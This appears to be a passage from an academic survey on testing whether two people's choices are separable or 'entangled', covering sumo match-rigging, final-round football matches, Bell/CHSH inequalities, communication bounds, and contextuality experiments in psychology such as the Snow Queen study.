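A professional sumo wrestler in the top ranks fights 15 bouts in a tournament, and the eighth win brings an extra gain in rank. A wrestler who can still finish with exactly eight wins may therefore value a victory more than his opponent does, which gives them a reason to trade wins. Duggan and Levitt concluded in *Winning Isn't Everything* (2002) that wrestlers do this. Wrestlers who won a bout they needed lost unusually often the next time they met the same opponent, as if repaying a favour. The pattern disappeared in periods of heavy media attention.

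In an appendix to *Entangled vs. Separable Choice*, Kashaev and colleagues reconstruct this result from a public archive. They call a wrestler "on the margin" if, in the last three days of a tournament, he can still finish with eight wins and seven losses. They compare his chance of winning the next meeting with his record in the two meetings before the bout he fought on the margin.

| Period | Result of the margin bout | Change in chance of winning the next meeting | Standard error |
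|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–2000 | Won | −9.4 points | 1.8 |
| 1989–2000 | Lost | +0.4 points | 2.5 |
| 1983–2019 | Won | −6.8 points | 1.0 |
| 1983–2019 | Lost | −1.0 points | 1.3 |

The reversal follows only a win, as expected if it is repayment. Later studies suggest that its strength has varied. Dietl, Lang and Werner find that rigging declined after January 2000 and returned between 2003 and 2006, and that the special reward for the eighth win disappeared and returned at about the same times. Hori and Iwamoto, in *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo*, also find less rigging in the top divisions after the period Duggan and Levitt studied.

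These results come from regressions. Kashaev and colleagues also test the random draw itself, using 833 sequences of two meetings between 344 pairs of wrestlers. In each sequence, exactly one wrestler is on the margin in the first meeting and neither is in the second. For each pair, the data include sequences with each wrestler as the one on the margin.

A card now lists how hard each wrestler tries in each meeting, depending on whether he is on the margin at the time. It also specifies who wins when both try equally hard. The test assumes no carryover, meaning that a wrestler's effort in the second meeting cannot depend on the result of the first or on who was on the margin then. Every card therefore gives the same winner of the second meeting whichever wrestler was on the margin in the first. This is marginality applied to two meetings instead of two people.

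We label one wrestler in each pair A, using a rule that ignores the results. A won 47.0 percent of the second meetings if he had been on the margin in the first, and 55.7 percent if his opponent had been. The test measures distance by adding up absolute gaps rather than squared gaps. The distance to the nearest mixture is 0.173. Nearly all of this comes from the 8.7-point difference, because closing it means taking about 0.087 from some outcomes and adding it to others. The bootstrap gives a p-value of 0.0225. Using only second meetings in the first ten days of a tournament leaves fewer bouts and raises the p-value to 0.080.

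The rejection depends on the no-carryover assumption, which limits the cards to eight combinations of results. If effort in the second meeting may depend on the first, the cards can produce all 16 combinations, and a mixture fits any data perfectly. The assumption excludes the repayment of favours, but also any other lasting effect of the first bout, such as an injury. The test can therefore show that the two meetings are linked, but the evidence for repayment comes from the contrast between winners and losers in the table.

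### Football matches in which a draw is enough

Before Denmark played Sweden at the 2004 European Championship, it was clear that a 2–2 draw would eliminate Italy regardless of Italy's own result. The match ended 2–2. In the main part of the same paper, Kashaev and colleagues use final-round group matches from the twelve championships between 1980 and 2024 to ask whether teams in such situations choose their effort separately.

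They call a team draw-safe if a draw would qualify it directly under at least two of the three possible results of the group's other, simultaneous match. A team needs a win if only a win would meet this standard. Both teams fit one of these descriptions in 53 of the 92 matches. The last column of the table gives the share of matches the first-listed team won minus the share it lost.

| Which team is draw-safe? | Matches | Draws | First team won | Second team won | Difference |
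|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13 | 4 | 6 | 3 | +0.23 |
| Second only | 16 | 4 | 2 | 10 | −0.50 |
| First only | 11 | 2 | 3 | 6 | −0.27 |
| Both | 13 | 4 | 7 | 2 | +0.38 |

Nobody observes effort, so the analysis infers it from results. It assumes that if only one team tries hard, that team wins, and that if both or neither try hard, they draw. Under these assumptions, T is 12.77 against a critical value of 9.49, with a p-value of 0.015. The p-value stays between 0.004 and 0.033 for different settings of the minimum weight.

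The data satisfy every CHSH inequality. A draw counts as a match in effort, so we can compute all four sums from the table, and none exceeds about 1.14 in absolute value. Kashaev and colleagues therefore suspect that marginality fails.

The counts support this. A draw does not show whether both teams tried hard or neither did, so we cannot check marginality directly, but we can check one of its consequences. The difference in the last column equals the first team's probability of trying hard minus the second team's, because matches in which both try hard cancel out. Under marginality, each team's probability depends only on its own situation. The differences for "neither" and "both" must then have the same total as the differences for the two mixed cases. The totals are 0.62 and −0.77. The gap of 1.388 involves eight frequencies, so the smallest correction that closes it has a squared length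 of 1.388²/8, and

53 × 1.388² / 8 = 12.77.

This is the whole statistic. The second part of the distance, where entanglement would appear, is zero.

The data also show no sign of arranged draws. When a draw suited both teams, 4 of 13 matches ended in one, as many as when it suited neither. The rejection comes from the teams' wins and losses, where the assumed link between effort and outcome is most doubtful. The assumption allows for neither luck nor differences in strength, so a strong team that eases off and still wins is counted as having tried harder than its opponent. The authors list a failure of this assumption as one possible reason for the rejection, and say that the result is not evidence of cheating.

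### No entangled human choices so far

None of these studies has found people whose choices satisfy marginality but are not separable. The sumo and football data both fail an equation that marginality implies, and the lottery choices are consistent with separability. In a simulation with a language model, Kashaev and colleagues constructed joint behaviour that passed tests of marginality and violated a CHSH bound in all 20 runs, with sums between 2.19 and 3.17.

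To find a human case, a researcher would need to observe the choices themselves, assign all four pairs of menus at random and collect many observations for each pair. Passing a test of marginality with a small sample would not be enough. With 13 observations per pair, as in much of the football data, how often a person chooses an option could differ by 20 percentage points depending on the other person's menu, and a test would usually miss it.

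## What does a rejection say about the two people?

If a test rejects separability and the rejection is not due to chance, at least one of three assumptions is false. The mixture may not be the same for every pair of menus, someone may respond to more than their own menu, or the records of menus and choices may be wrong. Influence between the two people is therefore only one possible explanation, and even if it is correct, the data may not show how strong the influence was.

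### Sorting, influence and bad records

Suppose that partners never communicate and that there are two kinds of couple. In like-minded couples, both partners follow (a, v) or both follow (b, w), equally often. In contrary couples, one partner follows (a, v) and the other follows (b, w), and either partner is equally likely to be the one following (a, v). A counselling service offers {v, w} to both partners only if they usually disagree, so contrary couples face {v, w} together and like-minded couples face the other three pairs of menus. The choice frequencies are then exactly those of the main counterexample, even though neither partner influences the other. Only assigning pairs of menus at random would rule out this explanation.

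Kashaev and colleagues give an example of secret agreement in which two suspects can each face a minor or a serious charge and must plead innocent (a or v) or guilty (b or w). The judge is lenient half the time and strict half the time. The suspects do well if both plead innocent before a lenient judge and both plead guilty before a strict one. But if both face the serious charge, an investigation will show that at least one of them did it, so they agree that exactly one will plead guilty, each equally likely to be the one. Each suspect pleads guilty half the time whatever the other's charge, so a court that checked only marginality would not detect the agreement. Firms that rig bids for road contracts could follow the same pattern, with high and low bids in place of the two pleas.

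Influence can also be harmless. For example, Chambers and colleagues point out that separability often fails in a household whose goods are complements. Suppose Ann buys coffee or tea and Bob buys something to put in it. If Bob can get milk or lemon, they have coffee with milk on half the days and tea with lemon on the rest. If his shop has only milk, they have coffee every day. Ann's probability of buying coffee then rises from 0.5 to 1 because Bob's menu has changed.

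When "Ann" and "Bob" are two decisions by one person, a rejection may mean that the person considered them together. Someone who wants exactly one filling course will choose a starter with the main courses in mind, and an investor may use one bet to hedge another. Kashaev and colleagues note that earlier tests could reject narrow bracketing only because people failed to maximise utility within one of the decisions. A test of separability avoids this problem because it allows any deterministic rule.

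Bad records can produce a rejection even when the choices are independent. Suppose Ann and Bob each toss their own fair coin, and a clerk mistakes every pair of choices that breaks the pattern of the counterexample for a typing error and deletes it. The remaining records reproduce the counterexample exactly. Errors about menus can also produce a rejection. If Ann's shop tends to run out of a on days when Bob faces {v, w}, a researcher who takes Ann's menu from the price list will think that Bob's menu affects her taste for a.

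Kashaev and colleagues could not tell which assumption failed in their football data. Besides the doubtful link between effort and results, they list possible reasons such as tacit coordination and differences between the teams that end up in each situation.

### A shared coin that marginality cannot detect

In the counterexample, Ann and Bob see the same toss of a fair coin. Ann takes the first option on her menu if the coin lands heads and the second if it lands tails. Bob does the same, except that he reverses his choice when they both face the menu {v, w}.

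Bob cannot follow this recipe in a separate room, because when he faces {v, w} he needs to know whether Ann faces it too. But nobody could discover this from his own choice frequencies. Reversing the result of a fair coin flip still leaves even odds, so he takes v half the time whatever Ann's menu is.

Bob's use of his knowledge of Ann's menu stays hidden only if the coin is fair. If it lands heads 60 percent of the time, Bob takes v with probability 0.6 when Ann faces {a, b} and 0.4 when she faces {v, w}. Marginality then fails by 20 percentage points, although Bob uses that knowledge just as before.

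Suppose that Bob ignores the coin and takes v whenever Ann faces {a, b} and w whenever she faces {v, w}. His probability of taking v falls from 1 to 0 when her menu changes, which is the largest possible failure of marginality. Yet he has learned the same fact about Ann as in the fair-coin recipe, where marginality did not fail. Sorting can also make marginality fail without any influence. For these reasons, Chambers and colleagues warn that the size of a marginality failure may not be a sound measure of influence.

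### How much do they need to communicate?

Another approach is to ask how much communication it would take to produce the data. Suppose a shared random draw decides in advance on which occasions Ann may send Bob a message, and let r be the share of those occasions. On the rest they use cards. The CHSH sum can reach 4 with a message and 2 without one, so

S ≤ 4r + 2(1 − r) = 2 + 2r.

They therefore need a message on at least a share (S − 2)/2 of occasions. This is the share that cards cannot explain, which is 20 percent for the softened counterexample with α = 0.4 and 10 percent for the two students. If marginality holds, messages on this share of occasions are also enough, because the rule is then a mixture of a separable rule and an entangled corner, and the coin recipe produces the corner with one message. Stefano Pironio proved in 2003 that a violation of any Bell inequality sets a minimum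 for average communication in this way, and that for every joint rule some inequality gives the exact amount needed.

*Certifying information flow in multi-agent behaviours* (Akbar, Pusuluk and Müstecaplıoğlu, 2026) starts from a fixed communication schedule, which specifies who sends messages to whom, when, and how many different symbols each message can use. People may also share random draws, as before.

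If Ann sends Bob one message and he sends none back, her choice probabilities cannot depend on his menu. When each person has two possible menus of two options, the paper proves that this is the only restriction, apart from the requirement that probabilities be nonnegative and sum to one. To produce any such joint rule, Ann uses shared random numbers to draw her choice and tells Bob her menu. Bob can then work out what she chose and draw his own choice with the right conditional probability. The message raises the number of deterministic rules available to the pair from 16 to 64, and a reply from Bob before Ann chooses makes all 256 available.

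The main theorem covers any number of people who each choose between two options. With the options coded as +1 and −1, the average product of a group's choices can depend only on menus that at least one member knows or could have heard about, directly or through others. For two people, this average measures how often they agree. The average must stay the same when only other menus change, and Akbar and colleagues prove that a schedule implies no other equations. If the data violate one of these equations, the violation shows which menu someone must have learned about.

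These equations cannot show that a message was too short. One procedure could use a yes-or-no message to tell Bob whether Ann faces her first menu, another whether she faces her second, and so on. No single message distinguishes all her menus, but weighted sums of such procedures, with negative weights allowed, reproduce every way Bob's choices could depend on her menu. Only inequalities can show that the message was too short, just as only inequalities can detect entanglement when marginality holds.

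In one of the paper's examples, Ann and Bob each hold a zero or a one, and Charlie must report one of the two numbers. Ann tells Bob her number, and Bob sends Charlie a single message without knowing which number Charlie must report. If Bob has four symbols to choose from, his message can convey both numbers and Charlie is always right. With three symbols Charlie can be right at most 87.5 percent of the time on average, and with two at most 75 percent, although the equations are the same in all three cases.

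The theorem takes the schedule as given and cannot be used to infer it. A violated equation shows that someone's behaviour depends on a menu, but not how that person learned the menu. The shared-coin data also do not show which person learned it, because the data would be the same if Ann, rather than Bob, reversed her choice.

### Selective influence in psychology

Psychologists have studied the same problem in experiments where a person gives two responses, each of which should depend on its own stimulus. For example, someone might judge the brightness of a light and the loudness of a tone. Influence is selective if the light affects only the judgement of brightness and the tone only the judgement of loudness. The two judgements may still be correlated, perhaps because the person's attention varies.

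Marginal selectivity, which goes back to work by James Townsend and Richard Schweickert in 1989, requires the frequencies of each response to stay the same when the other stimulus changes. This is marginality, and it does not guarantee selective influence. Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Janne Kujala's joint distribution criterion gives the full condition. A single joint distribution of the responses to all the stimuli, including those that nobody can face together, must match the data for every combination that people do face. For Ann and Bob, this is a joint distribution of four answers, two each. A box of cards is exactly such a distribution, so selective influence is the same as separability, with stimuli in place of menus.

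In *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making* (2018), Basieva, Cervantes and colleagues say that behavioural experiments never satisfy marginal selectivity. This matters for a series of studies that looked for violations of Bell inequalities in human thought. In 2013, Diederik Aerts, Liane Gabora and Sandro Sozzo asked people to choose one of two animals and the better match from two animal sounds. They used two pairs of animals and two pairs of sounds so they could apply the CHSH inequality.

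Cervantes and Dzhafarov (2017), in *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful*, object that the CHSH inequality does not apply to such data, because its derivation assumes that the choice between tiger and cat is the same whichever sounds are on offer. When the sounds were growls and whinnies, 86 percent of people chose the tiger, but only 23 percent did when they were snorts and meows. This gap of 63 points already rules out separability, so a large CHSH sum adds no evidence against it.

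Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, reach a similar conclusion about the wider literature on "entangled" concepts. None of the data satisfy marginality, so no model in which two parts of the mind answer separately can fit them, not even a quantum one.

### The Snow Queen experiment

Cervantes and Dzhafarov designed an experiment with correlations strong enough to stand out despite failures of marginality. They told participants about four characters from Hans Christian Andersen's *The Snow Queen*. Gerda and the Snow Queen are beautiful, while the Troll and the old Finn woman are unattractive. Gerda and the Finn woman are kind, and the other two are evil. Each participant chose one of two characters and one of two characteristics, and the choices had to fit the story.

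In January 2017, 1,799 people completed the task online. Each saw only one of the four combinations, because someone who saw several would remember earlier answers. About 92 percent chose a correct pair. The table shows their choices.

| Characters | Characteristics | Chose the first character | Chose the first characteristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerda or Troll | Beautiful or unattractive | 88.7% | 88.7% |
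| Gerda or Troll | Kind or evil | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Snow Queen or Finn woman | Beautiful or unattractive | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Snow Queen or Finn woman | Kind or evil | 62.6% | 37.4% |

Correct answers match for the first three combinations, because Gerda is beautiful and kind and the Snow Queen is beautiful. They never match for the last, because the Snow Queen is evil. The main counterexample has the same pattern, so the CHSH sum is 4. But marginality fails badly, since the share choosing "kind" falls from 84 to 37 percent when the characters change.

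### Contextuality-by-default

Dzhafarov, Kujala and co-authors developed a theory called contextuality-by-default to analyse such data. They treat a choice between Gerda and the Troll as one random quantity when the characteristics are "beautiful" and "unattractive", and as another when they are "kind" and "evil". Gerda's shares in the two cases were 88.7 and 84.1 percent, so the two quantities could agree at most 95.4 percent of the time. They calculate this maximum for each of the four questions, and call the data contextual if no single distribution can both reproduce the data and reach all four maximums.

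With four combinations of two-option questions, the data are contextual when

S − 2 − Δ > 0,

where S is the largest CHSH sum in absolute value and Δ is twice the total change in the four choice probabilities. If marginality holds, Δ is zero and this is the ordinary CHSH test. In the table, the changes are 4.6, 21.1, 5.0 and 46.7 percentage points, so Δ is 1.548 and the excess is 4 − 2 − 1.548 = 0.452. The 99.99 percent confidence interval runs from 0.226 to 0.668. Including the incorrect answers lowers the excess to 0.279, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.506. All earlier behavioural data had failed this test, and Dzhafarov and co-authors had suggested that human behaviour might never pass it.

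Basieva and colleagues then ran six experiments with 6,192 people. In one, participants advised a fictional Alice on two courses of a meal, and she wanted exactly one of them to be high in calories. Some chose a starter and a main course, some a main course and a dessert, and others a dessert and a starter. No fixed set of answers can meet her wish for all three pairs, because at least two of the three courses must be both high or both low in calories. In another experiment, Alice came to two forks in a path and wanted to walk in directions as similar as possible. West goes with north-west, north-west with north, and north with north-east, but north-east goes with east rather than west.

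Five of the six experiments gave a positive excess, between 0.76 and 1.55. The sixth, a task about choosing figures of similar colour, gave −0.98. Marginality failed in all six, so none of them found an entangled choice rule. The choice frequencies were steadiest in an experiment about buying presents, but even there they differed by 6 to 10 points between groups of about 2,050 people, far more than chance would explain.

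One objection is that the instructions produced the correlations. In the six later experiments, the software did not accept answers that broke the rule, so S had its largest possible value by design. Cervantes and Dzhafarov reply that people could still have divided between the correct pairs in ways that fail the test. Moving each share in the table by seven points, some up and some down, would have removed the excess, and about two thirds of randomly chosen divisions fail. The result was therefore not inevitable, but the dependence between the choices is easy to explain, because every participant saw both menus and had to match them.

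A more basic objection is that Δ may not capture all the influence of one person's menu on the other's choice. If the shared coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, only Bob's probability of taking v changes, by 20 points, so Δ is 0.4 and the excess is 1.6. Only the 0.4 would count as "direct influence" in the theory, although the whole pattern arises because Bob learns Ann's menu. Cervantes and Dzhafarov accept that "direct influence" is a mathematical term and does not describe a mechanism. They add that all known examples of hidden influence are artificial and that slight changes expose them, as a biased coin does here. This is reasonable for particles, which have no motive to hide anything, but suspects who know about the test have good reason to use a fair coin.

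### Counting the occasions that cards could explain

Broom and colleagues extend their measure, the largest share of occasions that cards could explain, to data that violate marginality. The measure is then the smallest of 128 sums of observed probabilities, and they show that none of these sums is redundant. Two upper limits on the share are easy to derive. On occasions that cards explain, a choice probability cannot change with the other menu, so the share is at most one minus the largest change. For the tiger, this limit is 1 − 0.63 = 0.37, or 37 percent. The CHSH limit of (4 − S)/2 still applies. With all Snow Queen answers included, S is about 3.35, so cards could explain at most a third of them.

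Broom and colleagues note that their conclusions differ markedly from those of contextuality-by-default. For example, the experiments with directions and coloured figures both follow the counterexample's pattern without exception, so the share that cards could explain is zero in both, as it is in the counterexample. Under contextuality-by-default, the directions data are contextual but the coloured figures data are noncontextual, so data can be noncontextual in this sense without being separable.

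The share gives the least influence that could explain the data, and two people who coordinate everything can still produce a separable rule. Sorting and errors in the records also lower the share. In a finite sample, chance differences alone will usually keep the estimate below 100 percent.

### Would entangled choices show that the mind is quantum?

Suppose an experiment found choices that satisfy marginality and violate the CHSH bound. Tull and Ozawa prove that a non-quantum process could still produce them if one decision came after the other and the first changed the mental state that the second depended on. The shared coin works this way when one person makes both choices and remembers the first menu. Akbar and colleagues show that the joint rule stays separable if each decision uses only its own menu and shared information, even with an added term modelled on quantum interference.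 Quantum-like rules for each decision would therefore not be enough by themselves to produce the violation.

To rule out ordinary explanations, Tull and Ozawa also want good reason to believe that the two decisions run in parallel. They suggest a possible experiment in which people watch a video and answer one question about the sound, such as whether it was loud or whether it was far away, and one about the image, such as whether it was red or whether it was natural. Each answer about the sound would have to be equally frequent whichever question people got about the image, and vice versa. Tull and Ozawa consider finding such data perhaps the main obstacle.
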